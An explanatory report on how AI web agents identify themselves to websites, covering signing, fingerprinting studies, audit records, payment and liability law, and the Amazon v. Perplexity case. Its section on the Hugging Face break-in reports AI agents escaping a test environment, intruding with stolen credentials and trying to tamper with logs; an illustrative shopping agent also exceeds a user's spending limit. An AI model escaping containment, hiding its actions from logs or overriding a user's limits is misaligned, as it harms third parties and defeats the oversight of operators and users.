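In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They selected these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that could work with little supervision and had a large audience or a major company behind them. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including how it identifies itself to websites. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30.

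The researchers found that 21 agents had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Seven had a published user-agent string and list of IP addresses that sites could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests.

Staufer and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that most agents do not disclose that they are AI, because they read documents without testing the agents, and an agent may disclose more than its documentation mentions. Thirteen of the 30 agents are also business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the businesses that use them. The figures on verification are more reliable, because most sites can check only the addresses and keys that a developer has published.

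### Which agents sign

More companies have since started signing their traffic, though often only part of it. Google calls its signatures experimental and signs only some of its agent's requests, according to Rijo. It advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default. Amazon still uses one key for all customers of its hosted browsers but plans to introduce separate customer keys.

*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change and found that few requests carried a signature.

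*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that don't use Web Bot Auth: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Atlas is a browser on the user's own computer. OpenAI does sign requests from ChatGPT agent, which runs on remote servers.

### How much traffic agents send

Most published figures cover bots of all kinds, and they vary with what is counted. Bots sent 57.4 percent of requests for web pages in early June 2026, according to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land. But TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, gives 35.5 percent of all web requests for July to September. Much of the difference is probably because people's browsers also fetch the images and scripts on each page, which many bots skip. Rynne Whitnah of IBM adds that Google shows people stored copies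 of some pages, which probably lowers the human count.

AI bots account for a smaller share, 13% of all web traffic according to the data company 51Degrees (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). Agents that act for users are a small part of that. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises an analysis of more than a quadrillion online interactions in 2025 by the bot-detection company HUMAN Security. Agent traffic grew very fast that year but remained a tiny percentage of the total. The trend also depends on who is measuring. Akamai saw agent traffic fall in late 2025, while its customers received 185 million more requests a day from AI bots.

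No published figure appears to exist for the share of agent requests that are signed, but two reports allow a rough upper limit. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) describes a month of data from the security firm HUMAN. If Muse sends more than half of agent requests and signs few of them, signed requests make up at most slightly more than half of the total, even if every other agent signs everything. The actual share is probably much lower, since several other agents sign only some of their requests or none.

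### Recognising agents without signatures

A site can also try to recognise agents by fingerprinting, which combines many small details of a visit, such as the browser's settings, how it opens an encrypted connection, and how the visitor types and scrolls. In 2026, three research groups tested this on websites they had built for the purpose.

Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents using only technical details, not how visitors behaved on the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used both technical details and behaviour to compare six agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers.

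Some of their results are F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses cases or makes false identifications and reach 1 when it does neither.

| Study | Best result | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | F1 of 1.00 | F1 of 0.93 to 0.97 on a kind of task the detector had not seen |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 99.3% accuracy | 80.6% accuracy from network details alone |
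| Kang and colleagues | 100% accuracy | F1 just above 0.60 after three requests |

Behaviour was often the most informative signal. In Wang and colleagues' test, typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave an F1 score of more than 0.99, while browser settings alone gave 0.82 because several agents used the same browser. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the detector's score from behaviour alone dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Kang and colleagues found that the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google looked almost identical at the network level and differed mainly in how they used the page. A site therefore has to let a visitor in and watch for a while before it can tell these agents apart.

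Agents on the user's own computer are harder to recognise than those in the cloud. Fayolle and colleagues found that local agents share the user's internet connection and often her browser, so their network details overlap with those of human users.

These near-perfect scores come from small, controlled settings. Wang and colleagues' detector classifies each visitor as either a person or one of the agents it was trained on, so it cannot identify a new agent. Their human visitors were all undergraduates, and Fayolle and colleagues' human baseline came from two of the researchers' own computers. Software updates can also change an agent's fingerprint.

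Even a small error rate matters when agents are rare. If a shop has 100,000 visits, 100 of them by agents, a detector that catches every agent but wrongly flags 0.7 percent of people would flag 100 agents and 699 people. Seven out of eight flagged visitors would be human. The shop could reasonably use the flags to decide whom to check further, but it would lose many customers if it blocked everyone flagged.

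Even a correct fingerprint match reveals less than a signature does. It suggests which product is visiting, but doesn't prove it to anyone else or show whose instructions the agent is following. Sites can also use the same browser details to track people, so a shop that fingerprints every visitor to find a few agents collects identifying information about all its customers.

The protection sites use can be much weaker than the researchers' detectors. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, apparently before Cloudflare introduced separate rules for agents in July 2026. The controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Meta's Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself.

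### How sites treat agents that identify themselves

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this treatment more broadly. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under different names, keeping the rest of the request the same. Some names belonged to AI fetchers, which retrieve pages to answer a user's question. When they used the name of OpenAI's fetcher, 74 percent of the sites sent the same page they sent to Chrome, 5 percent sent a different one, and 21 percent refused. Only 5.7 percent refused an unknown research bot. About 29 percent of the online shops refused the AI fetchers.

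In 88 percent of the cases where a site refused a fetcher, the site's public robots.txt file did not exclude that fetcher. Cloudflare and Akamai served 49 percent of the sites but accounted for 75 percent of the refusals, so whether a site refuses a fetcher often depends on rules at these two companies that outsiders cannot read.

Chen and colleagues could not sign requests as OpenAI or Anthropic, but they could ask Anthropic's real fetcher, whose IP address sites can check against a published list, to open 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it. The fetcher received 77 percent of the pages, the sites blocked only 2 percent, and the fetcher declined 14 percent. Most of these sites had apparently refused the imitation because it could not prove it was Anthropic's fetcher, and were willing to serve the real one.

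This is good evidence that verification helps an agent gain access, at least for one company's fetcher. Chen and colleagues recommend signatures for operators without their own address ranges, but they did not test signed requests. They also skipped login and shopping-cart pages, so their results are little evidence about purchases.

The researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the version served to browsers. One, a major news publisher, served AI bots a page containing a bank's sponsored text that human readers did not receive. A user whose agent summarised that page would have no sign that the text came from an advertiser. A site that verifies signatures could target agents with such text more reliably, and researchers would struggle to detect it because they cannot produce the signatures.

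### What each institution sees

| Institution | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Requests to its own pages, any signatures, its own orders | The agent's visits elsewhere, the user's instructions |
| Content delivery network | Requests to all its client sites | Traffic on other networks, the user's instructions |
| Card network | Payments, and which registered agent made them if the shop uses the network's protocol | Browsing that doesn't end in a payment |
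| Operator | Its own agents' instructions and steps | Other operators' agents |
| Regulator | What companies publish or hand over | Everyday agent traffic |
| Researcher | Public documents, visits to test sites | Companies' private records, pages served only to verified agents |
| Public | Overall traffic figures, lists of verified bots | Individual acts |

Many sites make little use of what they could see. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test by DataDome, which sells bot protection, in which 65.3 percent of 21,491 sites let in all ten automated test visitors. This shows that most sites were not acting on whatever they saw, but not how many failed to detect the bots, since a site may recognise a bot and still admit it. AI requests to login pages had also increased eightfold over six months.

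Content delivery networks can see more of an agent's activity than a single site can, because they can compare its behaviour across many sites. Akamai verifies signatures before requests reach the site, labels requests with valid signatures as coming from a validated bot, and applies the customer's rule to allow, delay, challenge or block them.

**Card networks** see the payment, which is the part of a purchase most likely to end in a dispute, but little of what led up to it. Southern reports that most agent requests in HUMAN's data went to product and search pages, and fewer to checkouts. If hidden text on a product page misleads Ana's subagent, the card network sees only the resulting payment. If an agent enters a card number at an ordinary checkout, the network may not be able to tell that an agent was involved.

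**Operators** have the most detailed view of any single purchase and decide how much of it to share with the user. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents gave a detailed record of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only warned users when they reached a limit. Ana may therefore know less about what her agent did than its operator does. When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, neither company can fully see what the other contributed.

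**Regulators** have no comparable routine view of agent activity. The EU's Digital Services Act lets authorities demand data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it gives approved researchers access to some of that data. This power does not cover content delivery networks, and it covers an agent only if it is part of such a platform or search engine. The EU's AI Act provides for authorities to request the logs of high-risk AI systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary shopping. Neither law requires companies to report how many agent requests they handle or how many of those are signed. A regulator investigating a particular company can often demand its records, but it first has to know which company to ask. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to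 require reports in a standard form.

Researchers mostly have to study agents from the outside, by reading documents or setting up test sites. As a result, they know a good deal about how a few agents behave in experiments and much less about what agents do in everyday use.

The **public** sees even less. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* shows which countries and networks send the most bot traffic and ranks verified bots by number of requests. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* tracks AI traffic across more than 5,000 websites. These totals can reveal a trend, but nobody can use them to identify the agent that made a particular purchase.

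### Agents with something to hide

Signing is voluntary, so the agents that sign are not a random sample. An operator whose customers want to buy shoes gains if shops recognise its agent, but someone who uses an agent to try stolen passwords does not. Supporters hope that signing will make agents visible to the sites they visit, but because of this selection problem, as more operators sign, sites may learn a great deal about the agents least likely to harm them and very little about the rest.

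An unsigned request is weak evidence of bad intent, because honest operators may also prefer not to identify their agents. Chen and colleagues found that 61 percent of the refusals their AI fetchers met disappeared when the same software stopped declaring itself an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use advertises an agent that browses "like a human", and that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

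The usual reply is that once most agents sign, the remaining ones will be easier to single out. Some made-up numbers show when this works. Out of 100,000 visits to a shop, let 90,000 be by people and 10,000 by agents, of which 100 are malicious. Then 9,000 of the honest agents start signing:

| Group the shop examines | Malicious share before | Malicious share after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned agents | 100 of 10,000, or 1% | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
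| All unsigned visitors | 100 of 100,000, or 0.10% | 100 of 91,000, or 0.11% |

If the shop can distinguish unsigned agents from people, signing makes its search for malicious agents ten times easier. If it can't, signing barely helps, because people don't sign their requests either and the malicious agents are hidden among them. The benefit therefore depends on fingerprinting or some other way to recognise agents, and the evidence that this works has so far come mainly from controlled tests. Even if the shop can recognise agents, 90 percent of the unsigned ones are harmless. Some will belong to new operators or to people running OpenClaw at home, so a shop that blocked all unsigned agents would mostly turn away honest visitors.

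The selection problem can also arise among signed requests. When a company signs requests for all its customers, someone copying a shop's prices can hide among the honest ones.

Signing is most useful for exposing impostors. If an operator signs every request, a site can treat any unsigned request in that operator's name as fake, without working out whether the sender is a person or a machine. But Google and Meta sign only some of their agents' requests, so an unsigned request in the name of one of those agents, such as Muse, could be genuine, and the site has to check its IP address instead.

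## Accountability: from a signature to someone who must answer

Accountability exists when an identifiable party must explain an agent's act and others can make that party bear the consequences. A signature can help to identify the party, but the rest has to come from records, rules and courts. The claim that identity brings accountability depends on five premises:

1. Someone can tie the act to an operator.
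2. The operator can tie it to an instance and a user.
3. Records of the act survive and reach whoever needs them.
4. A law or contract makes one of the parties answerable.
5. Somebody can enforce that law or contract.

All five have to hold in the same dispute. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

### Tying an act to an operator, an instance and a user

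Web Bot Auth helps most with finding the operator. A verified signature gives the shop a web address and evidence the shop could not have forged itself. But to sue, the shop needs a company's legal name, which the owner of a web address can often keep private. Visa's and Mastercard's directories may solve this problem, because operators must register with the network. None of this helps if the request is unsigned or a thief has the key. If someone runs OpenClaw at home, there is no separate company to find.

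The operator's own records have to provide the link to an instance and a user. Some protocols make that link easier to check. In Hardt's AAuth, each instance has its own key, and an open AP2 mandate specifies the key of the agent that may use the mandate. OAuth is less precise. According to Flanagan, its client identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it, and the OAuth and workload identity groups discussed this at their joint session in November 2026.

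The remote browser company also has to record which customer's session ordered Ana's shoes. The shop therefore depends on two companies to trace the order to her, and either might prefer to be vague if a precise answer would show that its own software failed.

### Records that outlast the agent

Most companies already keep logs, but each covers only part of the story. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a payment system that logs "payment executed" without any link to what the user wanted or approved. Their draft, written for the IETF, proposes four kinds of record:

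| Record | What it captures | Example from Ana's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals | Ana asks for running shoes for at most $120 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | The main agent lets the subagent place an order until 10:30 |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in what an agent may do | Ana's approval adds permission to place orders |
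| Action | What happened at the point where the act took effect | The shop receives an order for $126 |

Two identifiers connect the records. A trace identifier stays the same throughout one job, and a parent identifier links an event to the one that led to it. Starting from the $126 order, an investigator could follow the parent identifiers back to the subagent's instructions and then to Ana's request, and see that she had set a limit of $120.

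Each party writes its own records. The shop records the request as it arrived, so an investigator can compare it with the agent's account. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also want the records stored separately from the agent, because an agent's account of its own actions cannot settle a dispute with an outsider.

They add two optional safeguards. One is attestation, which is evidence of what software was running, and how it was configured, when the record was made. The other is a transparency log, a public or shared list that its keeper can add to but not rewrite. The log issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that the record existed or quietly change it. But a false record would also get a receipt, so investigators would still have to compare it with the other parties' records.

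The draft lists three problems it does not solve: a site that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the parties, and bad behaviour that originates in the model. It also leaves how long to keep records to later guidance. That matters for Ana, because US credit card holders generally have 60 days after a statement to dispute a billing error. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days may have no records left when she disputes a charge.

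Kuehlewind and Birkholz prefer to store a hash of the data an agent received, rather than the data itself, to protect privacy. A hash alone would not be enough in the case of the $119 shoes, where a false product description misled Ana's agent. The hash can show that a saved copy of the description matches what the agent received, but nobody can reconstruct the description from it, so somebody still has to keep the page.

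The trace identifier creates a privacy problem because sites could use it to link a user's activity. The draft suggests that whenever a request leaves a company, the company should replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code that only it can decode. The shop would then learn less about Ana, but an investigator would again have to ask her operator.

### The AUDIT session and NIST's project

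This work is at an early stage. The draft lists 11 specifications that engineers might still have to write, including the format of the records. The subject had its own session, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether a topic has enough support and a clear enough scope for organised work.

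Kühlewind's request for the session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), last updated in May, aimed to form a working group and set aside 45 of 85 minutes for the proposed charter. It listed overlaps with Web Bot Auth, OAuth and several other groups, so much of the work would be connecting existing standards. At least one competing design exists, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), which proposes packages of evidence that an outside regulator could inspect.

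In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can use existing standards to identify their agents, limit what they may do and log their actions. NIST's guidance is usually voluntary for private companies. The project could give Ana's operator a tested way to keep good records, but it would not give Ana or the shop a right to see them.

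Good records also have to reach the people who need them. A state attorney general can subpoena them. Ana's bank can ask the shop for evidence but usually has no relationship with her operator. Ana depends on what the operator chooses to show her.

### Who answers under existing law

American law has long allowed software to make contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, lets a party prove attribution in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A shop could therefore offer a valid mandate as evidence that an order was Ana's.

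Neither statute settles what happens when the agent exceeds its instructions. Under the law on human agents, a customer may be bound by a purchase she never allowed if her own conduct led the shop to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The shop that sold Ana's shoes could make this argument because it never saw her $120 limit. Its argument would be weaker if it had received the limit with the order.

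Payment law adds separate rules, and the type of card matters:

- With a US credit card, the holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But the law defines this as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the holder receives no benefit. Ana authorised a purchase and has the shoes, so her claim would probably fail.
- With a US debit card, the official commentary on the federal rules covers a customer who gives someone her card and permission to use it. If that person exceeds the permission, the customer is fully liable until she tells her bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. The commentary has family members and co-workers in mind. A bank could argue that it also covers an agent's operator, but the argument is weaker if the agent only ever had a restricted token.
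- In the European Union, the bank has to show that the customer authorised the payment. Under the current payments directive, a record that someone used her payment credentials is not necessarily enough to prove it.

The European rule fits the evidence about agents best. It treats a valid credential as evidence of consent but not proof, and it requires the bank to supply whatever else is needed to prove it.

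Card networks also have their own dispute rules, which bind banks and shops by contract. In a chargeback, Ana's bank returns her money and recovers it from the shop's bank, which usually takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence. The shop normally bears the loss from online fraud, but if the customer's bank authenticated her through an approved procedure, the loss usually moves to that bank. Other dispute categories cover goods that never arrived or don't match their description, and charges that differ from the agreed total.

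Ana's complaint fits none of these categories well. No thief used her card, the shoes match their description, and the shop charged the $126 it displayed at checkout. The operator, whose software ignored her limit, is normally not a party to a chargeback. The bank can move the loss among Ana, itself and the shop, but it cannot use this procedure to make the operator pay.

### Whether an agent must say what it is

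The main disclosure laws of 2025 and 2026 protect people from mistaking software for a human. Maine passed a law in 2025 on chatbots that deal with consumers, and California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has a similar disclosure duty for AI systems that interact directly with people. These laws don't create a general duty for a shopping agent to identify itself to a website. Ana's agent might have to disclose that it was an AI if it chatted with a human sales assistant, but it can load a page and submit an order without dealing with a person.

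The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require agents to identify themselves in the United States, but it is still a bill. For now, a site that wants them to do so has to rely on its own terms and technical controls.

### Making the rule stick

Chargebacks are the cheapest way to enforce any of these rules. Ana complains once to a company where she already has an account, and the banks can move the money without finding the operator. A lawsuit over $6 would cost far more than it could recover. Cloudflare or a card network could remove the operator from its list, which might deter carelessness but would not compensate anyone.

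When a harm is large, a company or a state has a reason to pay for lawyers. A rule can therefore look effective in a famous case and still do little for people with small losses, who are likely to be the more common victims of shopping agents.

### Ana's disputed $126

When Ana tells her bank that she never agreed to $126, the evidence lies with at least seven parties:

| Party | Records it may hold | What they could show |
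|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her copy of the conversation, her card statement, the shoes | What she asked for and received |
| Operator | Her instruction, both agents' steps, the signing log | Whether the agents knew about the limit and why they exceeded it |
| Remote browser company | Its customer's name, session times, possibly the pages opened | Which operator's session placed the order |
| Content delivery network | The request's headers, the result of the signature check | Which address signed the request, and when |
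| Shop | The basket, the checkout total, proof of delivery | What it offered and sold |
| Credential provider, if there was one | The Payment Mandate, the token's limits | Whether Ana had approved an amount of $126 |
| Card network and banks | The card or token, the shop, the amount | That the payment took place |

Suppose first that Ana signed no mandate and her agent paid with an ordinary stored card. The shop can produce a signed request, a $126 checkout page and proof of delivery. Only Ana and the operator have a record of the $120, so the bank has no independent evidence of it. The operator can be identified with near certainty, and its logs may show that its subagent treated delivery as separate from the price. Ana will probably still lose the dispute with her bank. She can return the shoes if the shop allows it, or ask the operator for $6, though its terms of service may limit what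 it owes her.

Now suppose Ana signed an open mandate with a maximum of $120. The credential provider should have refused to issue a token for $126. If it issued one anyway, its own records show the mistake. The signature identifies the operator no more precisely than before, but Ana's position is much better because a company other than the operator received her limit and had a duty to apply it.

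### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has sued over a shopping agent whose maker was known. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that the company's AI products would not have permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal demand to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

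In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that it entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. By that reasoning, Ana's agent would need the shop's consent as well as hers.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

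1. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.
4. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's.
5. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person".
6. The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the user.

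The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon's evidence of harm did not convince them. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), that evidence included the claim that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty about when the operator of an agentic AI tool answers" for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in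 the lower court.

The appeals court didn't decide whether a shopping agent must identify itself. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the court found Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so it had no need to consider whether Perplexity had permission. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open claims based on contract and other wrongs. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

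Amazon could use those terms to require identification, and an earlier case suggests that this can work. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling against LinkedIn under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

But hiQ had broken the agreement itself, whereas with a shopping agent the terms primarily bind the user. In comments published in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable. He points out that if people had to check every site's terms before sending an agent there, they could unknowingly run serious legal risks. Ana is even less likely to know whether her agent announces itself, since the operator decides that.

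The ruling also depends heavily on where the agent runs. Comet runs on the user's own computer, whereas Ana's subagent controls a browser on a company's servers, which contact the shop directly. Cooley warns that cloud agents like Ana's carry more legal risk. The court's reasoning thus favours local agents over cloud agents, even though local agents are harder for sites to recognise and cloud operators can most easily sign their agents' requests. An operator that followed only the legal incentives might move its agent onto the user's computer and leave its requests unsigned.

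### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and stopped it on 13 July. Its staff then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and reconstructed the timeline and the list of affected credentials. Even with these detailed records, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but could not identify the model behind it.

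The answer came from OpenAI's internal logs, where the company found supporting evidence on 18 and 19 July, according to *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Exploits Hugging Face Data Pipeline*, a summary by the security company Rescana. The two companies made contact on 20 July, and OpenAI published a first account the next day. Until then OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing, according to Reuters reporting cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

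No agent credential appears in these accounts of how the companies traced the attack. The relevant credentials were the stolen ones the agents used to get in. Web Bot Auth would probably not have changed this, because an operator signs the traffic it means to send, and these agents had escaped the channels OpenAI meant them to use. Instance identifiers in OpenAI's internal logs could have helped its staff identify the sessions involved, but Hugging Face could not have looked them up.

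Outsiders later examined the records on OpenAI's terms. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in all. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026), which is good evidence for keeping records where an agent cannot reach them, as Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend. METR had already called for such inquiries in the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and independent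 researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

A coalition of states demanded more openness from OpenAI in August, and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the suit mainly claims that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which would make it a "public nuisance" under state law, and that it misled people about safety. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major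 AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The court has not yet ruled on these claims. They concern how OpenAI built, tested and described its models, so California does not need to identify which agent ran each command. But California also alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough. Even a state with subpoena powers can have trouble finding out what happened when the defendant holds most of the records.

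### Does liability need identity?

One view is that accountability has to start with identity. A court cannot order an unknown party to pay, and a shop cannot complain to an operator it cannot find. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent that does something consequential. She writes that if her agent exceeded its budget for a trip, knowing who took part, what authority they had, and what each did would presumably help decide who should bear the cost. Without that information, the loss may stay with whoever suffered it first.

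The other view is that the law can hold operators responsible for whatever their agents do, without tracing each act to an instance or a user. A customer who slips on a wet supermarket floor can sue the supermarket without knowing which employee left it wet. Such a rule would also give operators a reason to keep good records, which they would need to pass a loss on to a user who had misused an agent. California's suit is close to this approach because it challenges the company's practices.

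Critics say operator liability can fall on the wrong party. The EFF welcomed the Ninth Circuit's decision because it sees the Assistant as a tool that users operate, and it fears that large companies will use hacking laws against developers of helpful software. The objection is persuasive when a user tells an agent to do something forbidden, but much less so when the agent ignored a proper instruction, because then only the operator could have prevented the mistake.

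The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of identity. Holding an operator liable still requires finding it, though not necessarily through a credential. Amazon knew from the start that it was dealing with Perplexity, and OpenAI found its own agents' traces in its logs. A small shop that receives a bad order from a company it has never heard of can't rely on either route, and a signature could be its only way to find someone to complain to. The identity of the instance and the user matters mainly afterwards, when the operator and the user disagree about who was at fault or a site wants to ban one customer.

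Ana's $6 loss suggests that better identification may not be the most urgent need. Every company involved in her purchase can be found, but she still has no clear right to recover the money from the operator whose agent overspent. Lawmakers could give her that right by making operators pay when their agents exceed a recorded limit, and by presuming that the user is right about the limit if the operator kept no record of it. Operators would then have to choose between paying small claims, insuring against them, and sending the limit to a company that can enforce it before the sale.
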